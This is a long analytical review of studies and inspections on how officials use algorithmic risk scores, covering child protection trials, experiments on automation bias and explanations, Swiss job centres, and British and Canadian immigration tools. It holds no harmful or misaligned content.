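The score led to more foster care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

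The increase in foster care is hard to judge by itself because the tool predicts foster care placement. If a high score makes officials more willing to remove a child, it helps make the prediction come true, and the tool will look more accurate than it was. The fall in later reports is better evidence that children benefited, but it is less independent than Colorado's hospital records because a child who has left home is less likely to be reported for something that happens there.

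*New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports* (LehighValleyNews.com) describes a demonstration at which Northampton County officials said their model considered previous removals, parents' mental health and earlier reports, but not race or criminal history. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 on a coloured dial. A "very low" risk meant the child had about a 1% chance of living outside the home within a year, and a "very high" risk meant about 38%.

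At the time, the staff who first read a report did not see the score. If they decided against an investigation, a supervisor had to approve the decision and ran the file through the tool. If the score was from 1 to 8, the supervisor did not have to read the file. The later randomised trial may have worked differently, but this arrangement shows that a score can remove human review as well as inform it. A fault that made scores too low, like the one in Allegheny County, could have caused supervisors to close files they would otherwise have read.

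### Morning and afternoon meetings

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a score in December 2021. Small teams there discussed reports in the morning and the afternoon, but for technical reasons only the morning teams could see the score. The person leading a morning meeting saw a number from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a risk category. The model had 460 inputs, none from the current report.

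Morning meetings may differ from afternoon ones for reasons unrelated to the score. For example, morning meetings get more reports of physical and sexual abuse, many of which probably came in the evening before. The usual solution is to measure the gap between morning and afternoon before the tool arrives, then see how much it changes afterward. The paper describes this method, difference-in-differences, as its design. But its limitations section says the researchers could not use the method, because timestamps were too unreliable to show which reports from before the tool arrived had gone to morning meetings.

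After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%. Without figures from before the launch, it is hard to know how much of this gap already existed, which is a serious weakness of the study. Its data contain about 130,000 observations, one for each child on each report, but its main regressions use only 6,845. Some of its comparisons also depend on whether the person leading the meeting chose to look at the score, and people may look more often when a case is difficult.

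Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and had no clear effect on high-risk ones. In their regression with the most controls, using the tool lowered teams' investigation rate by about nine percentage points for low-risk reports and about two points for very-low-risk ones. The difference between the two effects is significant only at the 10% level. They also report a shift towards less intrusive assessments for low-risk families.

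These effects came mostly in the early months and then faded, although teams looked at the score more often over time. The teams may have learned to predict the score, they may have got used to ignoring it, or the model may have become less accurate. If they could predict it, they had learned something useful from the score, even though switching it off no longer made a difference.

The researchers also compared reports just below and just above the cutoffs between risk categories. Crossing from orange into red made an investigation more likely, even though the estimated risk on either side was almost the same, which suggests that the colour itself influenced some decisions. But this evidence is weak, because most of the other cutoffs had no effect and crossing from "very low" to "low" was followed by fewer investigations.

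The evidence on what happened to the children is limited. Removals within 75 days were more common when teams had used the tool (0.36% against 0.13%), but there were only about 16 and 10 cases. Children whose teams had used the tool were less likely to be reported again within two years in one comparison and more likely in another.

### Why the results differ

| | Children with high scores | Children with low scores | Later outcomes |
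|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | no increase in investigations | little change overall | fewer injury admissions |
| Baron and colleagues | more foster care and services | little change | fewer reports of maltreatment |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | no clear change in investigations | fewer investigations at first | mixed results |

The two randomised trials disagree less than they seem to about whether high scores lead to more intervention, because the Colorado finding is about the decision to investigate and the Northampton finding is about foster care and services. Grimon and Mills found no significant effect on foster care, but they warn that removals were so rare that their trial would probably have missed even a large change. The results on services are harder to reconcile, since the Colorado teams did not provide more services to high-scoring children. Supervisors in Northampton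 may have followed the score more closely than the Colorado teams, whose members had to agree.

The researchers also draw different lessons about high scores. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk reports unless the team explains why not, because the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. Grimon and Mills estimate that such a rule would have added little in Colorado, where teams with the score already seemed to be finding the high-scoring children in most danger. They also estimate that letting the score decide alone would have done no better than the teams using it, even on assumptions that favour the score, although the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers disagree partly about what counts as success. The model is designed to predict removals, so it has an advantage when removals are the test, and hospital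 visits are a fairer test of whether children were safer.

Haim and Vaithianathan's study almost certainly took place in a different county from Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, although they do not name the county and its teams and model closely resemble those in the trial. Black children made up 17% of their sample, compared with only 3.6% of Grimon and Mills's. Their county also introduced its tool in December 2021, when the Colorado trial had been running for a year. Grimon and Mills's county is probably Larimer. In March 2021, the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021) listed Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer as the counties already using its hotline tools. Grimon and Mills mention the first two as earlier examples, which leaves Larimer.

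The three studies are not entirely independent of one another, because all are connected to Rhema Vaithianathan, who also helped to build the Allegheny tool. Her centre in New Zealand built the Colorado tool and won the contract for Northampton's, and she is an author of the study of morning and afternoon meetings. In Colorado, the centre also supplied the scores and the record of which families were in each group. A coding error by the developers complicated the random assignment, and Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children whose original assignment had been overwritten. The hospital records are a useful safeguard because neither the developers nor the teams produced them.

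### What it would take to test hidden inputs

None of these studies isolates the effect of hiding a score's inputs, because none compared officials who could see the inputs with officials who could not. The Colorado teams knew roughly what the model used. In Northampton, the county had publicly named some inputs, but that does not show what supervisors knew during the trial. In the western county, the screen showed no inputs, and it is unclear how well the teams knew which records the model used.

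The officials in all three places could also read the case records. The Colorado result therefore suggests that a score can help officials without a case-by-case explanation if they have the family's file and new information from a caller. It is much weaker evidence that a score would help a benefits official who gets an unexplained flag and has little other information.

A direct test would need two groups of officials who both see the score, with only one group also seeing what raised it. Seeing those reasons would probably have a smaller effect than having a score at all. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many cases, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For injury admissions, that would mean about 18,700 children instead of 4,681. At the pace of the Colorado trial, a single county would need more than five and a half years to reach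 that number. Researchers could measure changes in officials' decisions much sooner, but those changes would not show whether the children were safer.

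## Experiments on how officials treat algorithmic advice

The child protection trials compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. They could not show whether officials would have treated a colleague's opinion the same way, or whether a list of reasons would have changed their decisions. Experiments with invented cases can test both questions, because researchers can change one feature of the advice and keep everything else the same. But participants are usually deciding about people who do not exist, and nobody holds them accountable for the result.

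Some of the early experiments concerned American criminal courts. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published studies in which members of the public read details of an arrest and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk estimate. Participants relied on the estimate more when it put a Black defendant at high risk or a white defendant at low risk, according to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants barely changed their predictions in response to the algorithm, even when they were told how accurate it was or could earn money for being right.

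Alon-Barkat and Busuioc saw two gaps in these experiments. First, the experiments compared an algorithm's advice with no advice, so numerical advice from any source might have had the same effect. Second, participants received no separate evidence that contradicted the algorithm, which a test of automation bias needs.

### An algorithm against a consultant

To fill these gaps, the two researchers ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board, a role that parents and other volunteers can hold there. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had.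 Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate but did not see what the scores were based on.

One teacher scored 4, and the others scored 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 always had either the best written evaluation or a mixed one, and one of the others had the only negative evaluation, so anyone who let the teacher with the 4 go was following the score against the written evidence. The researchers based this design on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher whose school district fired her because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

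The table shows how many participants let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two studies, the source of the score made almost no difference. Their combined results are compatible with the word "algorithm" doing anything from lowering the share of participants who followed the score by about two percentage points to raising it by about four, so the word may add a little authority but not a lot. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a consultant.

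Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same advice. They conclude that they found no automation bias, but the term usually has a broader meaning. If 60% of each group had followed the score, the comparison would also have shown no difference, even though most participants would have been disregarding the evidence in front of them.

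Few people followed the score, which is somewhat reassuring. But no group judged the teachers without scores, so the studies cannot show how many of the 11% acted because of the score and how many were careless or had other reasons. Those who followed it were also not obviously wrong, since a person who believes a score is 95% accurate has some reason to prefer it to a few lines from a personnel officer.

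### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. Some participants saw three teachers with typical Dutch surnames, while for others the lowest-scoring teacher was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This analysis included only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.

| Lowest-scoring teacher let go | Algorithm, Dutch name | Algorithm, Moroccan name | Consultants, Dutch name | Consultants, Moroccan name |
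|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among members of the public, 12.3% let the teacher go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as selective adherence to both algorithmic and human advice. The statistical evidence is borderline, since the difference is significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04) but not in an ordinary two-sided one (*p* = 0.08). The researchers justify the one-sided test on the grounds that they had predicted the difference's direction. Nearly all of the difference comes from the group with the consultants' scores, so the study gives very little direct evidence of selective adherence to an *algorithm*. It also doesn't show that algorithms protect people from prejudice, because the gap between the two groups could be due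 to chance.

Another difficulty is that only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan name. Some participants might have been more willing to dismiss El Amrani whatever her score. To distinguish that prejudice from selective use of the advice, the researchers would have needed a group in which El Amrani had a high score or no score.

The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to let the teacher go if she had the Moroccan name. They took part a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of an algorithm in public use. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They also consider the possibility that the civil servants wanted to look unprejudiced because they were answering a survey from a panel with government links.

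The scandal may also explain why civil servants trusted the algorithm less than the consultants. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, since the group was much smaller and still followed the algorithm less often. The study also does not show how long such wariness lasts.

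### Overseers who knew that the AI discriminated

One might expect reviewers who can see a model's inputs to correct for the ones that should not count. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a relevant experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the Commission published its full report in January 2025.

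The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for work. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value and could send back any amount. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums and who would repay. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

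The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with help from the fair model, the generic model or neither. Their pay depended on how many sums their chosen worker had solved or how much their chosen borrower had repaid. Very little was hidden from them. They saw how important each characteristic was to the model and which type of applicant it favored, and each applicant's profile had plus and minus signs next to every characteristic. The researchers also warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

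The professionals still followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model.

The models still changed whom professionals chose. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. People can reject much of a model's advice and still absorb its bias if their rejections are mostly unrelated to that bias. For example, ignoring half the recommendations at random would weaken a bias towards men but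 not remove it.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They add that professionals followed the generic model more often when it favored the same kinds of candidates they did. Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody looked at the model, because a person who prefers to hire men will often agree with a model that favors men. Comparing the experimental conditions is more informative. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model, so the models seem to have added or removed bias without changing how much those preferences mattered.

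EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from its experiment that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, is more encouraging. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is better, an AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. The candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791, and recruiters who searched by hand without the recommendations scored 0.813.

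Like the studies of racial gaps in Allegheny County, these two studies make partly different comparisons, so their findings can both be true of the same office. The Joint Research Centre compared people who had an AI with people who had none, and found that a biased AI made their decisions worse. The recruiting study compared people who had an AI with the AI's recommendations alone, and found that people made the results fairer.

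### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment in which experienced reviewers made real admissions decisions at a selective American university. It covers 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 cycle. The researchers built two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission, using the same method and inputs for both, but trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap across all applicants was about one and a half points.

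Admissions officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random. This avoided an ethical problem, because deliberately showing them a worse score for some applicants would have been hard to justify. When the models disagreed, about 4.4% of applicants were admitted if officers saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

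The researchers say that their data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. A smaller effect could still matter, because so few people are admitted. If 4.0% of applicants with the lower score get in, one more percentage point would raise their chances by about a quarter. The result is good evidence that officers did not simply copy the score, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference.

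The paper also reports results by the size of the disagreement. Some signs in that breakdown seem to be reversed, by the paper's own definition. With the signs corrected, officers admitted about 2.4 percentage points more applicants when they saw a score three points higher, but about 4.3 percentage points fewer when they saw one five points higher. The second figure is based on only 462 applicants, and there is no obvious reason why a much better score should hurt an applicant's chances, so these results are more likely to be due to chance in small groups than to a real pattern.

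The researchers do not treat their result as proof of good oversight. Officers might have given the score a lot of weight while sensibly discounting small differences, or they might equally have paid it hardly any attention. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models predicted admission from past decisions, so the same pattern would appear if officers had never looked at the score. People also don't agree on who deserves a place, so nobody can count the mistakes that officers caught.

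The university had made the score easy to set aside by describing it as a rough guide to which files might need attention, using no threshold, and giving officers essays and recommendation letters to read.

### Whether reasons help people catch mistakes

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it helps them reject wrong advice without rejecting too much good advice. Many experiments measure trust or agreement instead, and these can rise even when reviewers catch fewer mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, reviewers accept 70 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 76 and 17. Agreement rises from 82 to 93, and correct decisions rise from 78 to 79, but reviewers catch only three of the tool's mistakes instead of eight.

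In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and varied whether an explanation came with them. The explanations had no effect on the officers' trust. Officers followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, so the advice had the least influence in the cases where they most needed a second opinion.

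Giving people reasons for a prediction can also lead them to dispute it. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment in which explanations listed the features behind a prediction. People tend to read such a list as a set of causes and compare it with what they already believe. This led to confirmation bias and made people more confident in some predictions than in others for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, an employment adviser who thinks age should not matter might see age at the top of the list and dismiss a sound prediction, or spend so long on that one item that they neglect the rest.

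More detailed explanations do not reliably solve this. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an iStart article, reports on a study in which people judged ideas with advice from a language model. Adding a written rationale made them more likely to follow the model, especially when it recommended rejection, and some of those rejections were mistakes. A fluent rationale can probably persuade people whether or not the advice is sound.

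Two experiments from late 2026 had more mixed results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a visual display of a model's bias on 48 people making parole decisions. With it, they made significantly fairer decisions than people given unexplained advice or no advice, and their positive predictions were more often right. But the display did not significantly reduce automation bias, and it made the system harder to use. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes while they planned shifts. They liked the explanations and spent more time looking at the part of the screen that showed them, but they accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. Three participants missed the explanations. Both studies are too small to rule out moderate effects.

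*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) provides the clearest case of an explanation leading people to reject advice. Participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override its recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-white. Those recommendations were the profitable ones, so participants were rejecting advice they thought unfair rather than correcting a bad forecast.

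When their bonus depended on repayment, participants still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because the avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have helped them combine the AI's prediction with their own information. If an agency puts the reasons behind an optional click, officials with targets to meet may therefore rarely open them.

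Overall, these experiments give weak support to the idea that explanations help people detect wrong advice. Explanations seem to work best when they expose a specific fault that the reader already knows to object to, and experience in the work probably helps too. But most of the experiments tested whether people could judge a model's reasoning. Officials would often need the inputs for a simpler task, checking that they are correct, and the experiments provide little evidence about that. A benefits officer may be unable to judge whether a model gives too much weight to unemployment, but can easily see that a claimant listed as unemployed started a job in March.

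### Colours, numbers and defaults

Agencies choose what to show and how to show it, and a Swiss experiment gives some evidence of the possible effects. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment in job centres in the canton of Fribourg, where a statistical model predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed. Caseworkers saw the prediction on a "barometer" that sorted people into risk categories. The experiment ran in 2013 and 2014 and covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Each caseworker received the prediction for a random half of their cases.

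Caseworkers recorded their own forecast before they could see the model's. On average, they expected people to be out of work for about 140 days, while the model predicted about 156. Forecasting first should keep reviewers from anchoring on the score, and it leaves a record of what they thought without it. But caseworkers forecast first in every case, whether or not they later saw the model's forecast, so the experiment does not show whether this order led to better decisions than seeing the model's forecast first.

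The canton intended the prediction as a second opinion, but it was not independent of the caseworker's own. After the first meeting, caseworkers entered their impressions of the job seeker's motivation, self-confidence and job applications, and the model used these as inputs. A caseworker who took a pessimistic prediction as confirmation could therefore be counting their own impression twice. Investigators in Rotterdam could likewise count a colleague's opinion twice.

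These results don't isolate the effect of the barometer's categories, because no group of caseworkers saw the same prediction as a plain number of days. The best evidence on the effect of colour still comes from child protection, and it is weak. It suggests that crossing from orange into red made an investigation more likely. Categories also discard information, because two people in the same category can have very different predictions.

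A precise number has the opposite problem, because it makes the prediction look more certain than it is. In the admissions experiment, scores from two equally defensible models typically differed by a point or more out of ten, so an officer who preferred a 7 to a 6 would often have been responding to the choice of training data. The Fribourg model's predictions were wrong by an average of 58 to 93 days, depending on the group of job seekers, so displaying "156 days" would also have been misleading. A range would convey the uncertainty better, though these experiments do not show that officials would use it well. They may simplify whatever they are given, as the child welfare staff in Wildeman's transcripts did when they ignored middling scores and reacted to extreme ones.

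A default goes beyond a risk score by recommending a specific decision. According to Arni and Körtner's summary, Albright's research on bail in Kentucky found that judges who followed a recommendation were less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffended. This gives officials a reason to follow a recommendation whether or not they believe it. Better explanations would not remove that reason, since a judge could understand why a recommendation was doubtful and still follow it to avoid blame.

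### From a survey to an office with targets

Fribourg's caseworkers received a forecast rather than a recommendation, and blame had a different effect. The canton wanted them to spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers revised their own expectations in response to the predictions, but then gave extra attention to the people predicted to find work soon. They were more likely to schedule a second meeting with these people within a month. These job seekers became willing to accept lower wages and left unemployment faster, but their eventual wages were no different.

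Arni and Körtner attribute this to how supervisors judge caseworkers. The Swiss system rates job centres on measures such as how quickly people return to work. Most supervisors check the ratings at least monthly, and 23% of caseworkers have written targets tied to them. A caseworker can plausibly blame a long spell of unemployment on a difficult case, but that excuse is much weaker if the model predicted a short spell. The safest response for caseworkers is to make sure that people who are predicted to find work quickly do so.

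This explanation fits the details fairly well. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment, which is when the prediction was easiest to meet. When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not put more effort into people they thought would find work quickly, so an ordinary habit of favouring easy cases does not explain the effect. However, the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see, so the role of blame remains an inference. Caseworkers may also have believed that their help would do the most good for people who were already close to finding work.

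A survey was unlikely to find this. Someone choosing among three imaginary teachers has no caseload to manage and no supervisor who will compare the outcome with the score. The Dutch participants also saw the written evaluation and the score side by side in a small table, so the contradiction was easy to notice. An official may have to request a document and wait a week for it while other files pile up. According to the admissions paper, people in laboratory experiments anchor strongly on a displayed score when they are short of time.

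Most surveys also leave out the negative consequences of disagreeing with the algorithm. The Joint Research Centre's experiment was somewhat more realistic because it paid the professionals for results. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right.

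These differences mostly suggest that surveys understate how far officials defer to a score, but officials in real offices do not always defer more. The admissions paper cites a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in which giving American judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges are unusually independent, and their authority does not depend on agreeing with a tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants were sceptical partly because they had little experience with algorithms, and that officials who work for years with a system that is usually right may come to defer to it more. Their participants each made one decision, with the contradictory evidence already in view. A claims officer might see hundreds of correct flags before a wrong one, and by then may no longer be looking for errors.

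## Immigration enforcement in Britain, Canada and the United States

In most of these experiments, rejecting advice took no more effort than accepting it, but immigration officials often work under conditions that make rejection harder. British enforcement staff reportedly have to explain why they reject a computer's recommendation, but not why they accept one. The American detention agency removed "release" from the recommendations its tool could make, so officers who wanted to release someone could no longer cite the tool's advice in support. Canada's visitor visa system avoids some of this pressure because its model can approve applicants but not refuse them, and officers do not see its analysis.

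### A reason to reject, but none to accept

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which migrants its staff should deal with next and what action they should consider. It released some documents about the tool after Privacy International, a campaign group, had spent a year requesting them and had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information.

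ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) gives the Home Office's description of IPIC. The tool applies "business rules", each of which includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions and recommends a next step. An invented example is a rule that finds everyone whose last appeal has failed and who has no other application open, and recommends that staff consider arranging their departure. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool lists the cases in order. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office stresses that nobody trained IPIC on past cases, so it has no learned weights like those in the French or Dutch models, though someone still chose the conditions and the order of priority.

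In October 2024, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reported that officials had to give an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. They also had less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, so a careless acceptance became final sooner. It is less clear how this second difference affects officials' decisions. The longer window for changing a rejection might make them more willing to reject, because they can undo a mistake, or it might give a manager more time to talk them out of it.

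The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when they think the action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. This extra step could be a safeguard, but staff may well enter an action they have already accepted without reconsidering it. None of these points contradicts Privacy International's account of the unequal paperwork.

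A small amount of extra work can change decisions in close cases. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one are equally bad in the official's eyes, each with a cost *L*, and explaining a rejection takes effort worth *e*. Rejecting is worthwhile only if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *e*, or *p* > ½ + *e*/2*L*

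An official who doesn't have to explain a rejection will reject any recommendation they think is more likely wrong than right. If the effort of explaining is a fifth of the burden that a mistake would put on the official (*L*), they need to be 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong before rejecting it, so they accept one that they think is 55% likely to be wrong. The effort feels larger when other cases are waiting. *L* includes only what the official feels, which may be much smaller than the harm to a person who is wrongly deported.

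The calculation also assumes that the official has read the file. An official who expects to accept most recommendations has less reason to read it, and without reading it can base *p* only on the tool's general reputation.

Asking officials to explain rejections is sensible because their explanations can reveal a bad rule. Hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores without anyone realising that the errors had a common cause, and written reasons might have exposed it sooner. But if only rejections need a reason, nobody can later tell whether an official who accepted had thought about the case. Asking for a short reason for a random sample of acceptances would take little extra work. The Home Office uses random samples to check its data and rules once a year, but it describes this as a check on the tool, not on how carefully staff read the files.

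### What IPIC recommends, and who may know

The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, "so as to progress that case towards some form of conclusion", and does not recommend whether to grant an application, whether to grant bail or on what conditions, or whether to order someone's removal. According to Privacy International, the training materials refer to recommendations about immigration bail conditions, deportations ("returns") and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay.

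Both descriptions could be accurate. Recommending a review of someone's bail conditions differs from recommending tighter conditions, but the difference matters little to the migrant if most reviews lead to tighter conditions. Acceptance rates for each rule, along with the outcomes that followed, would show how much the difference matters in practice.

Staff seem to see much more than the public does. The Home Office argued that it could not release "the individual factors and information that caseworkers use to make a decision", such as the barriers to acting in a person's case, because migrants could use them to avoid enforcement. It also feared that disclosing the tool's filters would reveal planned operations. Privacy International replied that to game the system, people would need to know how it weighs each factor as well as what it recommends, and be able to change those factors. The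 ICO sided with the Home Office in November 2024, on the lower of two legal thresholds, which requires only that disclosure "would be likely" to cause harm. Its decision covered what the Home Office had to publish and did not assess how well staff review the recommendations.

Seeing the factors behind a recommendation helps an official only if those factors are correct. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which the Home Office had listed people under the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official who checks a recommendation against the record that produced it will not detect an error in that record.

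The group has since complained about a second tool, which concerns GPS ankle tags. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool calculates a "harm score", which determines the minimum time that a person on immigration bail will wear a tag. The tool also recommends whether the person should keep the tag or move to a portable device that requires them to submit biometric information several times a day. The Home Office used it for more than 1,700 quarterly reviews over 80 days in 2023. If staff treat the minimum as fixed, a review before it expires can do very little for the person wearing the tag.

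Privacy International's complaint, filed in August 2025, argues that "design nudges" lead staff to accept both tools' recommendations with little scrutiny. It also says that the Home Office carried out no proper data protection assessment of the tagging tool. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) still listed no outcome in May 2026.

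### Red, amber and green visas

The evidence is better for an earlier Home Office tool, because inspectors watched people use it. From 2015 the department sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool", which used a series of yes/no questions to rate each application green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). Officers saw the colour before deciding whether to issue the visa. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined the tool's use at visa centres in Croydon and Istanbul.

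The table gives the figures for visit visas at Croydon in January and February 2017 from *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017). The last column is based on an assumed working day of seven and a half hours.

| Rating | Applications | Visas issued | Daily target per officer | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96% | 75 | 6 minutes |
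| Amber | 3,662 | 81% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 49% | 25 | 18 minutes |

The colour determined how long an officer had to look for a reason to disagree with it. Six minutes is enough to approve a simple application, but refusing a green one took more work. The officer had to write a refusal notice and keep copies of the relevant documents, while an approval required no copies. Officers also had to keep copies if they issued a visa to a red applicant. At Croydon, officers did their own photocopying, and the targets made no allowance for it.

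Managers then concentrated on checking decisions that went against the rating. Officers at Croydon made more than 3,600 of these in the two months, or over 700 for each of the five managers. Green approvals, the most common decision, did not require a check, so managers were unlikely to find anything an officer had missed because the rating was green.

Bolt warned that the ratings could create "confirmation bias", in which officers look for evidence that fits the colour and give less weight to the rest. The most direct sign of this came from managers, who told inspectors that a rating was only an indicator but appeared to cite it to justify particular decisions when inspectors disputed them.

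Officers issued visas to almost half of the red applicants, so they clearly did not treat red as an order to refuse. But, as with the university admissions scores, the approval rates don't show whether the colour influenced decisions, because the same pattern could appear even if no officer looked at it. Showing its influence would require a comparison with officers who could not see the colour.

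In its response, the Home Office (2017) denied that streaming determined the final decision, saying that officers had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules. It also said that a new checking system, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection, included random checks that would cover green approvals. This answers much of Bolt's criticism of the checks, provided the person checking does not also start from the colour rating.

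The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, later took the Home Office to court over the tool's use of nationality. The charity argued that the tool created a feedback loop in which refusals of applicants from "suspect" countries justified keeping those countries on the list, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the charity's barristers. The barristers also argued that the Home Office had encouraged officers to use the ratings in their decisions, a stronger claim than Bolt's warning about unconscious bias.

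The home secretary suspended the tool from 7 August 2020, before a judge had ruled on these arguments. The government's lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean accepting the allegations, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that the colours changed officers' decisions. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found, with qualifications, that the replacement system appeared to comply with equality law.

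### Canada: the model approves, officers refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) also sorts visitor visa applications, but it divides the work differently. Canadian departments must complete a questionnaire, called an algorithmic impact assessment, about such systems. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the visa system's assessment and a technical review by Canada's National Research Council with what applicants wrote online.

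According to the assessment, the model sorts applications from abroad into tiers by complexity. It can automatically approve some applicants as eligible, meaning that they meet the conditions for a visit, but only an officer can refuse an application. An officer must still check these applicants' admissibility, which covers matters such as a criminal record, and can reconsider their eligibility if something looks wrong. Officers decide all other applications.

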